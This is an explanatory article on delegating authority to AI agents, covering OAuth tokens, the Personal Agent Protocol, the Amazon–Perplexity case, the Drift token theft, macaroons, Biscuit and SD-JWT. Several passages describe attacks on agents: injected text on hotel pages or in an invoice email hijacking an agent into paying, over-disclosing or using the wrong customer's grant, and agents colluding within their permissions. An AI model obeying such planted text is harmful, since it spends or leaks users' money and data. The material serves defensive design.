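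Even so, cancelling a token may not end the agent's access immediately. Many companies issue access tokens as signed statements, which each of their servers can check without a database lookup. Cancelling the refresh token prevents the agent from getting new access tokens, but the current one stays valid until it expires. With one-hour tokens, Ana's cancellation takes up to 60 minutes to take full effect, and 30 on average if she cancels at a random moment. A sensible chain would accept such tokens for room searches but check the database before making a booking. Neither the cancellation nor the database check recalls a booking request that the chain has already passed to another company.

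### A visit under the Personal Agent Protocol

Under OAuth, a program's maker has traditionally had to register with each company and read its documentation. Ana's agent can't do that for a hotel it found five minutes ago. The Personal Agent Protocol, nicknamed Poppy, standardises an agent's whole interaction with a company, from finding it to working in the customer's account. Meta leads the protocol with Sierra, which builds customer-service agents for companies. According to PyTorchKR's *Personal Agent Protocol 1.0 공개* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum, the two companies announced the protocol on 6 October 2026, published a draft three days later and released version 1.0 in mid-November.

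According to the Personal Agent Protocol's website, *An open protocol for every company and every personal agent*, companies currently either shut agents out or end up giving them all of a customer's powers. The protocol adds levels of access in between. In the website's hotel example, any agent may search for rooms, but an agent may see reservations only after the user has signed in and may book a room only with the user's approval.

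Ana's agent starts by fetching a file from a fixed address on the chain's website, `/.well-known/poppy.json`. The file identifies the company, lists the scopes an agent can request and the interfaces it can use, and points to the chain's sign-in server. The agent then fetches that server's description and checks that it lists the chain's domain. Without this check, a fraudulent site could present the chain's sign-in server as its own.

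The agent then opens a session without signing in and receives a short-lived signed token that lets it look for rooms and ask about cancellation terms. The same session covers the company's programming interfaces, its web pages and conversations with the company's own agent. If the user's agent later signs in, the chain can connect the booking with the earlier questions, according to *Poppy (Personal Agent Protocol)* (2026) on poppy.md, an independent site that tracks the standard.

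When the agent needs the account, Ana signs in on the chain's own page and chooses what to allow. A company may also let the agent sign in for her with her email address and password. This suits companies whose login pages are awkward to adapt, but it gives up much of the advantage of OAuth. The resulting token is limited to the scopes the chain permits for that kind of sign-in, but an attacker who has taken over the agent could use the password on the ordinary website, where those limits don't apply.

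In the October draft, the customer could choose only between read-only and write access. Version 1.0 lets each company define its own scopes and describe them in plain words. In the specification's example, as PyTorchKR reproduces it, a shop has separate scopes for seeing orders, changing orders and managing saved addresses. The file also contains hints for the agent, for instance that a change to an order is irreversible. Ana could therefore let her agent make bookings without giving it access to her saved addresses. She still couldn't use scopes like these to set a limit of 400 euros.

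Companies can control the amount through their own approval step. Turkish Airlines lets an agent look for a business-class upgrade but has the member approve it before paying. Mercury, a financial technology company, accepts requests to send money but executes them only after they pass the account's approval policy. In both cases the company enforces the limit, but only for its own transactions. If Ana's agent visits two hotel chains, each will ask her about its own room without knowing about the room at the other chain.

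### Keys, rotation and what is still missing

*Personal Agent Protocol 0.11* (Charles, 2026) describes software by the company Datalayer that implements both sides of the October draft. The software ties tokens to a key with DPoP, a 2023 IETF method for proving possession of the key. The agent signs a new proof for every request, including retries, and each proof includes the time and the address the agent is calling.

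The tokens that give lasting access to the account also rotate. Each time the agent refreshes its access, the server issues a replacement and stops accepting the old token. If a thief copies the token and refreshes first, Ana's agent will later present a token that has already been used. The server can't tell which caller is legitimate, so the usual response in OAuth is to cancel the whole grant and have Ana sign in again. A lost reply can have the same result, because the agent never receives the replacement and tries the old token again. Signing in again takes Ana only a minute. A more serious weakness is that rotation doesn't reveal the theft if Ana's agent never tries to refresh again.

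Datalayer's software also gives each company a different identifier for the same user, so the hotel chain and an airline can't match their records on Ana by comparing identifiers. Version 1.0 changed how the protocol applies existing standards, so developers need to check these details of the October draft against the newer text.

Adoption looked broad in November, but at least some sites still used an older version that is incompatible with the new one, 1.0. Sierra announced that every shop on Shopify, the e-commerce platform, publishes the discovery file automatically, and that Muse, Meta's personal agent, looks for the file on every site it visits. On 17 November, PyTorchKR checked the files of three Shopify shops and Mercury and found that all four followed version 0.4, so an agent that supported only 1.0 couldn't have used any of them.

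Signed approvals, push notifications and payments tied to an approval are still on the roadmap. An extension that Datalayer implements comes close to signed approvals. The company granting access proposes an action as a numbered revision, the person approves exactly that revision, and the agent confirms it. If the price rises from 380 to 395 euros, the chain has to make a new revision and Ana has to approve again. This resembles AP2's closed mandate, except that AP2 also requires a signature that outsiders can check.

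### What Ana cannot prove to anyone else

The chain's token works only at the chain. A hotel outside the chain has no reason to honour it, and Ana's bank can't use it to check whether she agreed to pay 380 euros. *Poppy vs MCP, A2A, UCP, ACP, TAP* (2026), from the comparison site poppy.md, describes the protocol as addressing whether the customer has allowed this agent to act on her account "here, and how far". Because the permission applies only "here", Ana must grant access again at every company.

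The lack of a signature matters most in a dispute. Suppose the chain charges Ana 900 euros for a suite and its log shows that she approved the booking, but she denies it. She has no signed copy of what she agreed to, and the chain, which has an interest in the outcome, can offer the bank only its own records. With an AP2 user credential, either of them could produce a mandate signed with Ana's key, and the bank could check it without trusting the hotel. Relying on the merchant's log is tolerable for a hotel room, since most online shopping already works that way, but it would be a poor basis for a mortgage.

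The company's control over the token also has commercial consequences. In *Sierra Personal Agent Protocol*, Neely (2026) expects most customers to accept the permissions a service recommends, so whoever sets the defaults will in effect set the standard. He adds that a protocol can determine who gets access but still leave open who is responsible when an agent makes a mistake.

### May a company refuse an agent its customer has authorised?

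A company that issues tokens can also refuse to issue them. The Personal Agent Protocol's hotel example includes "Blocked" as one of the choices. Mainly because of Amazon, people are now debating whether the law gives the customer any say in this.

In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI search company whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop in the user's own Amazon account. Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, which penalises accessing a computer without authorisation, and on a similar California law. It complained that the assistant didn't identify itself as an AI agent, broke Amazon's terms of service and carried on after Amazon told Perplexity to stop.

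On 9 March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to keep its AI shopping bots off Amazon while the case continued. According to the law firm Cooley's summary, *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the court reasoned that Amazon hadn't authorised the access and that the users' permission made no difference. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended the order before it took effect, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported.

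On 4 August a panel of the same court set the order aside. According to McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, the panel reasoned that the statute applies to a person who gains access, and that the assistant is "a tool, not a person". On the evidence before it, the panel concluded that users, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's servers, through their own computers. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary customers criminals for using an agent.

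Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, calling the tool "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court refused on 10 September, so the August ruling stands (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The lawsuit continues in the district court. Amazon now accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals judges something that its own servers contradicted (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). This could matter a good deal, because the panel limited its decision to the record it had.

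In September, Amazon turned to the simpler method of blocking Muse from its store, after asking Meta to remove Amazon from the assistant. Bishop (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* that Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency. Amazon also plans to block Google's and OpenAI's shopping agents, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026). The August ruling doesn't forbid this, because it concerned whether an agent's maker breaks an anti-hacking law, and a shop can block software without invoking that kind of law.

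### The case for the platform and the case for the user

The platforms' best precedent is a 2016 decision of the same appeals court, *Facebook v. Power Ventures*. Power Ventures ran a service that used people's Facebook accounts with their permission. The court held that Facebook could withdraw the service's access even though users had shared their logins, and that continuing after a written demand to stop was unauthorised access. The argument behind the decision is that access requires permission from both the user and the company. Ana can decide who acts for her, but the account runs on the company's machines, and she can't permit their use on the company's behalf. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) notes that no court had applied this framework to AI agents before the Amazon case.

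The practical reasons also have merit. A shop that can't tell an agent from a customer can't apply a lower spending limit to it or ask for an extra confirmation. If a malicious web page hijacks the agent, the shop receives an order that looks identical to one of Ana's and may have to pay for the return. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, grants in a comment beneath McCarthy's article that operators need the power to exclude to fend off hostile attacks, but he expects them to claim more of that power than they need.

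On the users' side, the digital-rights group EFF told the court that users, not Perplexity, operate the assistant. By this argument, if Ana may compare rooms and book one by hand, she may use a program to do so. McCarthy's earlier article, *When Can Amazon Block an Agentic AI Service*, went further and criticised the district court for overlooking that the agent acts as the user's delegated representative. There is also a competition argument. Amazon has its own shopping assistant, and if it can block all the others, its customers will have to use an assistant that works for the seller.

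The court accepted EFF's argument but not McCarthy's, and the two lead to different results. If the assistant is merely Ana's tool, Ana is the one using the site, and the site can regulate her. A footnote in the opinion confirms that Amazon may still do so through its terms of service. Goldman points out that customers might then face claims themselves. The ruling does not create a right to delegate, which would require a company to deal with an agent that its customer had properly appointed. The tool argument might not even cover an agent that contacts Amazon from its maker's servers, since the judges stressed that access came from the users' own computers.

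The users' case is weakest where it defends concealment. Ana can appoint an agent without having it pass as her, and a shop that knows it is dealing with an agent can offer it limited access. But as long as companies may refuse any agent for any reason, agents that identify themselves are at a disadvantage because they are easier to block. The Personal Agent Protocol can make granting access more attractive to companies, but it can't require them to do so.

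### The Drift theft

Drift was a chat program, partly run by AI, that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. To look up and record information about those customers, it needed access to the companies' accounts at Salesforce, which stores sales records and support conversations. Each company had approved the connection through OAuth, and Drift's owner, Salesloft, held the resulting tokens. In August 2025 someone used stolen Drift tokens to copy data from Salesforce accounts on a large scale. Google's researchers told reporters they knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

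Drift stored those organisations' tokens together in its own systems, so an intruder could steal them in one break-in even if no organisation had made a mistake with a password. According to Salesloft's notices, which summarise an investigation by Google's security firm Mandiant, the break-in began with Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service for storing source code. The intruder had access to that account from March to June 2025, later got into Drift's cloud environment and took the customers' tokens from it.

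Google's Threat Intelligence Group published *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* on 26 August 2025. The report dates the first misuse to 8 August and the last misuse it observed in Salesforce accounts to 18 August. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens for Salesforce, and Salesloft issued its first public notice of a security problem in Drift.

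Google added on 28 August that the intruder had also taken tokens for Drift's email connection and used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google revoked those tokens itself.

| Exposure | From | To | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed theft from Salesforce accounts | 8 August | 18 August | 10 days |
| First known misuse of Salesforce tokens until their revocation | 8 August | 20 August | 12 days |
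| First known misuse of email tokens until Google announced their revocation | 9 August | 28 August | 19 days |

The exposure window, usually given as twelve days, was at least that long. It opens when a thief obtains a usable token, which may be well before the first known misuse. Salesloft's account gives no date for the theft. If the intruder took the tokens at the start of the break-in, in March, the window was more than five months.

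The revocation worked well because Salesforce had issued the tokens and was the only party that accepted them. It could cut off every Drift connection at once, including those the thief hadn't touched. Honest customers lost their connection too, which was a reasonable trade-off. However, the last observed theft was two days before the revocation, so the thief may already have finished. Detecting the theft sooner would have protected more data than a faster way of cancelling tokens.

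Salesforce couldn't cancel the email tokens because Google had issued them, so they remained a danger after 20 August. A company with ten connected services needs each of the ten issuers to cancel its own tokens.

Tying the tokens to a key would have helped only if Drift had stored the key separately, because an intruder who can read tokens in a cloud environment can probably also read a private key stored next to them. If the key had been in secure hardware, the intruder would have had to stay inside Drift's systems and have the hardware sign each request. Rotating the refresh tokens might have raised an alarm once both Drift and the intruder had tried to use the same one. Narrower scopes would have limited the damage whatever the intruder had stolen. According to Google, the intruder exported customer accounts, user records and support cases in bulk, and it is hard to see why a chat program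 needed permission to do that.

The support cases were the most dangerous part of the stolen data, because customers paste passwords and keys into support requests when something doesn't work. Google concluded that the thief was mainly after these credentials, and saw searches of the data for passwords, access keys to Amazon's cloud service and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage company. Revoking the Drift tokens did not disable any of them. The Amazon keys, for example, stayed valid until their owners replaced them, and the owners first had to find out which keys they had included in support requests.

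Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, reported in *The impact of the Salesloft Drift breach on Cloudflare and our customers* (2025) that the thief had taken text from its support cases between 12 and 17 August. Salesforce and Salesloft told Cloudflare of the theft on 23 August, three days after the revocation. Cloudflare then searched the stolen text, found 104 of its own access tokens and replaced them all, though it had seen no sign that anyone had used them.

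## Passing part of the authority to another agent: tokens that can only be narrowed

Ana's travel program could hand the hotel search to a room finder, an agent run by another company. The hotel then receives a request from a program that Ana's mandate doesn't name. The hotel needs evidence that the room finder's authority comes from Ana and is no wider than the travel program's. AP2 doesn't cover this step, and OAuth's nested record of actors shows only who passed the work to whom.

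The travel program could relay every request itself, but then it would have to stay online and handle all the traffic. It could also ask the hotel chain for a weaker token each time it takes on a helper, but this requires an extra exchange. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a way to avoid both by letting whoever holds a token make a weaker one from it without contacting the issuer.

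### Macaroons: restrictions that a holder can add but not remove

A macaroon is a token with a list of restrictions, all of which a request must satisfy. It relies on HMAC, which hashes a text together with a secret key to produce a tag. Nobody can compute the tag without the key, or work out the key from the tag.

Suppose Ana's hotel chain issues her travel program a macaroon with a limit of 400 euros. For the room finder, the program adds a limit of 300 euros and restricts the city to Lisbon. The room finder then gives a third agent, a price checker, a version that allows only searching. If K is the chain's secret key and n the macaroon's serial number, the tags are:

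```
T0 = HMAC(K,  n)
T1 = HMAC(T0, "price ≤ 400 euros")
T2 = HMAC(T1, "price ≤ 300 euros, city = Lisbon")
T3 = HMAC(T2, "operation = search")
```

Each tag is the key for the next. The macaroon contains the serial number, the restrictions in plain text and only the latest tag. The room finder holds T2, so it can compute T3. The price checker holds T3 and could add a deadline in the same way. To remove "operation = search", it would need T2, which it can't recover from T3. Editing an earlier restriction doesn't work either, because changing 300 to 3,000 gives a different T2 and so a different T3.

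When a request arrives, the hotel chain recomputes the tags from K and compares the last one with the tag it received. It then checks the request against every restriction. The protection depends on the room finder keeping T2 secret, since anyone who has T2 can book.

A restriction can also require a fresh statement from another service, for instance that Ana is still logged in there. Birgisson and colleagues consider this their main innovation because the hotel chain needs no direct relationship with that service.

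Macaroons also take little computation. On the server used for the paper's measurements, one tag took 2.8 microseconds, while a signature with RSA, a widely used public-key method, took 458. Checking a macaroon requires K, though, and anyone who knows K can forge macaroons. This suits a hotel chain that accepts only its own tokens, but an independent hotel could check the token only if the chain trusted it with K, and so with the power to issue more. Macaroons also have no formal standard, which Madden (2024) gives as a reason for caution.

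### Biscuit: a chain that strangers can check

Biscuit is a token format that keeps the macaroon's main property but replaces the shared secret with public-key signatures. According to Biscuit's specification, any system that knows the first public key can verify a token.

Birgisson and colleagues had already sketched such a chain. Each holder creates a new key pair, signs the public key together with the restrictions, and gives the private key to the next holder, which can use it to sign another block of restrictions. The price checker can't delete the last block without the private key that signed it, which the room finder did not pass on. The verifier checks the first block with the first public key, finds the next public key in that block, and continues to the end of the chain.

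Clever Cloud's *Biscuit, the foundation for your authorization systems* (2021) explains that a macaroon's restriction is just a string of bytes, so every developer has to invent a language for it. Biscuit also supplies that language, basing it on Datalog, a simple logic language for stating facts and testing conditions against them. According to Biscuit's Haskell documentation, a holder can seal a token so that nobody can add to it. The Eclipse Foundation, which hosts open-source projects, took on Biscuit in 2025 and lists implementations in five programming languages.

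As with a single mandate, the hotel still needs separate evidence that the first key belongs to Ana.

### One chain, worked through

Suppose now that Ana signs the first grant herself and, for this example, leaves the city open.

| Grant | Allowed operations | City | Spending limit | Valid until |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana to travel program | Search, book | Any | 400 euros | Friday |
| Travel program to room finder | Search, book | Lisbon | 300 euros | Thursday |
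| Room finder to price checker | Search | Lisbon | 0 euros | Wednesday |

Under the narrowing rule, each grant may reduce the authority it passes on but never enlarge it. A number can stay the same or go down, and a list can keep the same items or lose some. The chain in the table follows this rule in every column. If the price checker asks a Lisbon hotel for its rates on Tuesday, the hotel should answer.

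If the price checker tries to book a room for 280 euros, the hotel must refuse. The price is within both Ana's limit and the room finder's, but the last grant doesn't include booking. A hotel that looked only at Ana's signature and the price would wrongly accept the booking.

The rule also applies to grants. Suppose the room finder tries to give the price checker a spending limit of 350 euros. That is less than Ana's 400, but the room finder has only 300 to pass on. Checking the signatures alone won't catch this, because the room finder can sign a grant for any amount. The verifier has to compare each grant with the one directly above it.

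In a macaroon, the added 350-euro limit is harmless because the request must also satisfy the older 300-euro limit. *AGENTCAP* (2026) rejects a request for wider authority as malformed, so the grant is never created. Both approaches keep the price checker within the 300-euro limit, but rejection also exposes a bug or an attack that would go unnoticed with a macaroon.

*Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) proves by induction that if every grant in a chain of any length is no wider than its parent, then no grant is wider than the first. The proof assumes that a trusted component checks every link before allowing an action. *Mandato* (2026) extends the rule to supervision, so if Ana must confirm a payment, no later grant can make that payment automatic.

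A verifier must also check that the links belong to the same chain. Otherwise an agent could take a narrow grant from one chain and attach it to a broader parent grant from another. *Access Control for Agentic AI* cites tests on 5,400 generated chains in which a system named cA2A rejected such splicing and took about 0.22 milliseconds per link.

### The Agent Identity Protocol

*AIP* (Prakash, 2026) applies these methods to AI agents. Its Agent Identity Protocol works with the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect agents to tools, and Agent2Agent, a protocol for messages between agents. At least two Internet-Drafts by other people use the same name for different designs.

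Prakash calls his tokens invocation-bound capability tokens. For a single step, the token is an ordinary signed record. For a chain, it is a Biscuit token with up to three types of block:

- The authority block contains the identity of whoever starts the chain, the permitted tools, a budget, an expiry time and the maximum number of further delegations.
- A delegation block names the agent that passes on authority and the one that receives it, reduces the permissions and states a purpose.
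- An optional completion block records a hash of the result and what the work cost. The agent that did the work signs it, so it is a claim that someone else may need to check.

In Prakash's example, a user's system lets a coordinating agent search and send email for 30 minutes with a 5-dollar budget. The coordinator passes only the search permission and 1 dollar to a specialist. The search tool receives the whole chain, looks up the first public key at a web address, checks the signatures and rules, and returns the results. An agent that exists for only a few minutes doesn't need a web address, because its public key can serve as its identity.

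The protocol added little overhead. Each delegation added 340 to 380 bytes, and verifying a chain of five took about 0.75 milliseconds in the slower of two implementations. In ten runs with a coordinator and a specialist, both using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model, the protocol took 2.35 milliseconds out of about 2.75 seconds, less than 0.1%. Everything ran on one computer, so these figures leave out the delay of looking up keys over the internet.

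Prakash then made 600 attack attempts, 100 of each type, against AIP and two simpler arrangements.

| Attack | No signatures | Plain signed token | AIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using a tool outside the grant | Accepted | Rejected | Rejected |
| Delegating more often than allowed | Accepted | Accepted | Rejected |
| Presenting an expired token | Accepted | Rejected | Rejected |
| Presenting a token signed with the wrong key | Accepted | Rejected | Rejected |
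| Leaving the purpose blank | Accepted | Accepted | Rejected |
| Altering a token | Accepted | Rejected | Rejected |

The perfect score shows that the software applies its own rules. It is weaker evidence of security, because each attack breaks a rule that AIP was built to check, and repeating a deterministic check 100 times adds little. AIP's advantage over plain signed tokens comes from two rules they lack. The limit on delegations is useful, but the purpose rule is weak because a dishonest agent can write "hotel search" and carry on. Prakash lists a comparison with OAuth 2.1, a more realistic competitor, as future work.

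Despite their name, the tokens aren't tied to one exchange. Prakash acknowledges that a thief can replay a captured token until it expires, unless the connection protects against this. He therefore prefers lifetimes of less than an hour. The first version has no working revocation system.

The budget also doesn't cap total spending, because AIP's verifier checks that the stated budget isn't negative but doesn't keep track of what agents spend. If the travel program gives 300 euros each to the room finder and to an agent that looks for apartments, both grants are narrower than Ana's 400-euro budget, but together the two agents can spend 600.

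### The Agent Passport System

*Agent Passport System (APS)* (Pidlisnyi, 2026) deals with shared budgets directly. It requires every grant to state limits in seven dimensions. A grant that omits a dimension is invalid, so an agent can't gain unlimited authority by leaving out a field.

| Dimension | Rule for the next grant | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Cover only actions that the parent covers | From search and book to search |
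| Spend | Keep or lower the limits per action and in total | From 400 to 300 euros |
| Depth | Allow at least one fewer further delegation | From two to one |
| Time | Stay within the parent's period | From Friday to Thursday |
| Reputation | Keep or lower the cap on the trust score that counts for the agent | From 80 to 60 out of 100 |
| Values | Keep all required rules, and add more if desired | Keep "disclose that you are an AI" |
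| Reversibility | Keep or lower the ceiling on how hard an action may be to undo | From any booking to refundable bookings |

The values rule ensures that a requirement stays in the grant, but not that the agent obeys it.

In APS, Ana's 400 euros is a limit on the combined spending of everyone below her in the chain. If the room finder wants to book a room for 280 euros, APS, like Provable Authority, reserves the money before the booking goes ahead. It reserves the 280 euros against both the room finder's limit and Ana's, or against neither. If the apartment agent then tries to spend 200 euros, APS refuses because the combined total would reach 480 euros, even though the agent's own limit is 300. Pidlisnyi says that without a shared ledger, a verifier must report the spending status as indeterminate and may not treat that as approval.

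APS allows each grant only one parent, and each action must rely on a single chain. If Ana and her colleague Ben each authorize the room finder to spend 200 euros, it can't combine the grants to book a 380-euro room. These restrictions make every booking easy to trace, but agents that draw on several sources of authority at once need a delegation graph.

As of July 2026, the released code did not fully implement the draft. It signed only the limits on scope, spend, depth and time. It enforced the other three as local policy, so an outside hotel couldn't verify them from the signed grant.

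APS is an individual Internet-Draft, which anyone may submit and which has no standing as an IETF standard. Such a draft expires after six months unless its author renews it, and the IETF asks people to cite it only as "work in progress". The current version of APS expires on 19 January 2027. A hotel could still adopt the format, but it couldn't be sure that other companies would do so or that the next version would be compatible.

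### When nobody can tell which rule is narrower

The narrowing rule works only if a program can compare two limits, which can be difficult even when the limits are numbers. If the travel program may send ten requests an hour, a limit of one a minute looks stricter but allows 60 an hour. A limit of eight a day is stricter, since it never allows more than eight in an hour.

*Agent Authorization Envelope (AAE)* (Kroehl, 2026), another individual draft, requires verifiers to reject a grant if they can't determine whether it is narrower than the one it comes from. They must also reject a limit that uses a different time window, even the harmless limit of eight a day, unless the parties have agreed on a method of comparison. A limit of 300 dollars under one of 400 euros fails too, unless the verifier has a conversion policy. These refusals are inconvenient, but guessing would let an agent widen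 its authority by choosing a unit that is hard to compare.

Narrowing is much harder to check when a request is written in ordinary language. Suppose Ana asks for "somewhere quiet near the river", and the room finder asks the price checker for "a peaceful place in the old town". No fixed procedure can establish that the second request is narrower, because that depends on what Ana means by "quiet" and on what the streets of Lisbon are like. Kroehl's draft therefore uses the written purpose only for audit logs.

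*DelegateGuard* (2026) avoids this problem by replacing sentences with labels in a hierarchy. Its software can determine that `contract.summarize/format` is narrower than `contract.summarize` because someone has defined the first as part of the second. This works for routine office tasks, but somebody must draw up the hierarchy in advance, and it will never contain everything a traveller might ask for.

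A language model can compare the sentences instead, but the result is less certain. *SentinelAgent* (2026), which covers agents in the US federal government, uses fixed rules to check six properties of a delegation chain and a model to judge whether each step preserves the original intent. The model at first caught 1.7% of malicious delegations, and 88.3% after training on 190 government examples. The complete system, which also checks the tool calls and outputs, caught every attack in the paper's own set of 516 test scenarios. A model's judgement is therefore useful as an additional warning, but a hotel shouldn't accept it as proof that a grant is narrower.

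A limit can also disappear when software turns an instruction into a credential. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user permits an agent to send one summary to Alice, and the system issues a general "send mail" credential. Every later grant can be narrower than that credential and still allow mail to Bob.

### Misuse of authority that an agent really has

A valid chain, like a single valid signature, doesn't guarantee that an agent is loyal, so the room finder can still book a poor room within its 300-euro limit. Prakash says AIP doesn't protect against such misuse or against agents that collude within their permissions.

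An agent with read-only access can still leak data. The price checker can't spend anything, but it has Ana's travel dates and could pass them to an advertiser. *DelegateGuard* therefore also narrows the destinations to which an agent may send data. In its example, the system refuses to create a grant that adds an outside web address to the parent's list.

In computer security, a "confused deputy" is a program that someone tricks into using its own authority on their behalf. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) traces one case through a chain of agents. A user asks an agent to summarise invoices in an inbox. One email contains a request for a payment. The agent passes the payment request to a finance agent without the original task's read-only limit, and the payment service accepts the finance agent's valid credential.

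Narrowing would have stopped this payment if the service had required a grant derived from the user's request, because a read-only grant can't be narrowed into permission to pay. It wouldn't have helped if the service also accepted the finance agent's standing permission to pay invoices.

The room finder faces the same danger when it works for several customers. Suppose it holds Ana's grant for 300 euros and Ben's for 900. Text on a malicious hotel page causes it to book Ana an 850-euro suite using Ben's grant. The chain leads correctly to Ben, the amount is within his limit and every signature is valid. APS's rule of one chain per action prevents the room finder from adding the two grants together, but not from picking the wrong one.

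The best defence is to ensure that the room finder has no access to Ben's grant while it works for Ana, for example by running a separate copy for each customer. This follows an older approach called object capabilities, in which a component can use only the permissions it has been given for the task. In the literature they reviewed, Surapani and colleagues found no agent framework that enforces this from the user through to the final tool.

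A hijacked travel program is worse, because it can grant an attacker's agent everything Ana allowed, up to 400 euros, without breaking the narrowing rule. *AGENTCAP* reduces this risk by requiring an explicit rule for which types of agent may delegate to which. Ana could also forbid delegation altogether. But the hijacked program could still take orders from the attacker and make the booking itself.

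## Recognition without full disclosure: selective disclosure and zero-knowledge proofs

When a hotel checks a delegation chain from Ana to her room finder, it reads every limit in the chain, including her maximum price of 400 euros. If it had planned to charge 380 euros, it now has a reason to ask for 400. The hotel needs to know only that this agent may book this room at this price, not Ana's maximum, the other hotels she would accept or what she has bought elsewhere.

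An ordinary signature makes it hard for an agent to show only part of its mandate, because the signature no longer verifies if the agent deletes a line. Selective disclosure avoids this problem because the signature covers hashes of the fields instead of the fields themselves.

### How SD-JWT hides a field

AP2 and Verifiable Intent both build their mandates on SD-JWT, a selective-disclosure format that the IETF published as a proposed standard in November 2025. *Selective Disclosure for JSON Web Tokens* (Fett, Yasuda and Campbell, 2025) defines an issuer that signs the data, a holder that keeps it and a verifier that checks it. For Ana's mandate, the issuer is the software that signs on her behalf, the holder is her agent and the verifier is the hotel.

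1. For each field that the agent may later want to hide, the issuer draws a fresh random number, called a salt.
2. It puts the salt, the field's name and its value into a short list, such as `["x7Rk...", "max_price", 400]`. The standard calls this list a disclosure.
3. It hashes each disclosure and puts only the hashes in the mandate.
4. It signs the mandate and gives it to the agent together with all the disclosures.
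5. The agent sends the hotel the signed mandate and the disclosures it wants to reveal.
6. The hotel checks the signature, hashes each disclosure it received and looks for the result in the mandate. If the agent has changed a value, the hotel won't find a match.
7. To prove possession of its key, the agent also signs a hash of everything it is sending, along with the hotel's name and a nonce.

The signature in step 7 also fixes the set of disclosures, so nobody between the agent and the hotel can add or remove one. The standard makes this step optional, but a verifier must decide in advance whether to require it. If the hotel checked the signature only when one was present, a thief could leave it out.

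Without the salt, the scheme would fail because the hotel could guess Ana's hidden price limit. If the issuer had hashed only `["max_price", 400]`, the hotel could hash the same list with 1 euro, 2 euros and so on until it found the hash in Ana's mandate. For limits up to 10,000 euros, that takes at most 10,000 attempts, which a laptop completes in a fraction of a second. OpenWallet Foundation Labs' *Selective Disclosure Mechanics* gives the example of a hidden age between 18 and 100, which takes at most 83 attempts.

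The standard recommends a salt of at least 128 random bits, which gives about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possibilities. A machine that tried a billion billion salts a second would need around ten trillion years to test a single price with every salt. Each field needs its own salt, because otherwise the agent would also reveal the salt for the price limit when it revealed the city.

None of this protects Ana from her own agent, which holds every disclosure. AP2 requires the agent to choose disclosures that give Ana as much privacy as possible while still proving its authority. If a language model makes that choice, a hotel could put instructions on its web page to make the model send everything, so ordinary code should choose the disclosures instead.

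### Enforcing a limit the hotel cannot see

AP2's *Checkout Mandate* lets the agent hide entries in two lists, the merchants it may buy from and the items it may buy. Suppose Ana approves six rooms at six hotels and the agent chooses Hotel B. The agent reveals the entries for Hotel B and its room, so the hotel sees six hashes in each list but can read only one entry in each.

The hotel must then find its own entry among those revealed. If the agent reveals no merchant, the constraint fails. A hidden entry counts as absent, so an agent can lose authority by hiding too much but can't gain any.

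By contrast, hiding a ban would make a mandate look broader than it is. If Ana's mandate allowed any hotel except Hotel C and the agent could hide that exception, Hotel C would see no reason to refuse. AP2 defines no list of forbidden merchants, and anyone who adds one as a new constraint must make sure the agent can't hide its entries. For the same reason, Fett and colleagues forbid issuers to let holders hide fields that the credential's validity depends on, such as the expiry time and the holder's key. They also tell verifiers to check that these fields are present. In AP2's examples, a single disclosure contains the expiry time, the agent's key and all the constraints, so the agent can't present the mandate without revealing them all.

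Ana's 400-euro limit is a single number, so the agent can't reveal only a harmless part of it. The agent can't hide the limit in AP2's *Payment Mandate*, but the mandate goes only to the credential provider, the card network and the hotel's payment processor, so the hotel never sees it. Verifiable Intent likewise has one part for the payment network and another for the merchant.

So a hotel can enforce a list with hidden entries if it treats those entries as missing. To enforce a hidden number, it has to rely on someone who can see the number or on a zero-knowledge proof. AP2's arrangement is sensible, but the payment processor works for the hotel. If a hotel chain owns its processor, only internal rules prevent the people who set the prices from seeing Ana's ceiling.

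The lists also reveal a little more than AP2's description suggests. Hotel B can count the hashes and conclude that Ana would accept five alternatives. SD-JWT offers decoy hashes, which match no real entry, to disguise the count. SD-JWT also keeps the entries of a list in their original order. If the agent listed the hotels by preference, the first hotel would know that it was Ana's favourite, so the agent should shuffle the list before Ana signs it.

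Hiding the ceiling also doesn't help much if the hotel can keep testing prices. It could offer the room at 500 euros, see the payment fail, try 300 and keep halving the remaining range. Ten answers are enough to find any ceiling below 1,024 euros to the nearest euro. Ana's agent should limit how many offers it will consider from one hotel and give no reason when it refuses.

### The same signature, seen twice

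Suppose Ana's agent also buys an undated museum ticket without giving her name. The agent proves her consent with the same bank-issued credential it used at the hotel. If the museum and the hotel later compare records, they'll find the same signature in both, and the museum will learn who bought the ticket. This property, called linkability, could also let others identify her if thieves published data from both businesses.

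Fett and colleagues warn that verifiers can recognise an SD-JWT even if the holder discloses nothing from it, because its signature and hashes are the same each time. AP2's sample credential is even easier to match, because one of the three fields it reveals to the merchant is the credential's own identifier. Merchants that receive Verifiable Intent's credential, which lasts a year, could link a year's purchases.

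A mandate can also make Ana traceable, because it names the agent's public key. If the agent uses the same key for every mandate, anyone who sees several of them can link them, even when a company signs the mandates for all its users. Using a fresh key for each mandate avoids this and takes almost no extra work.

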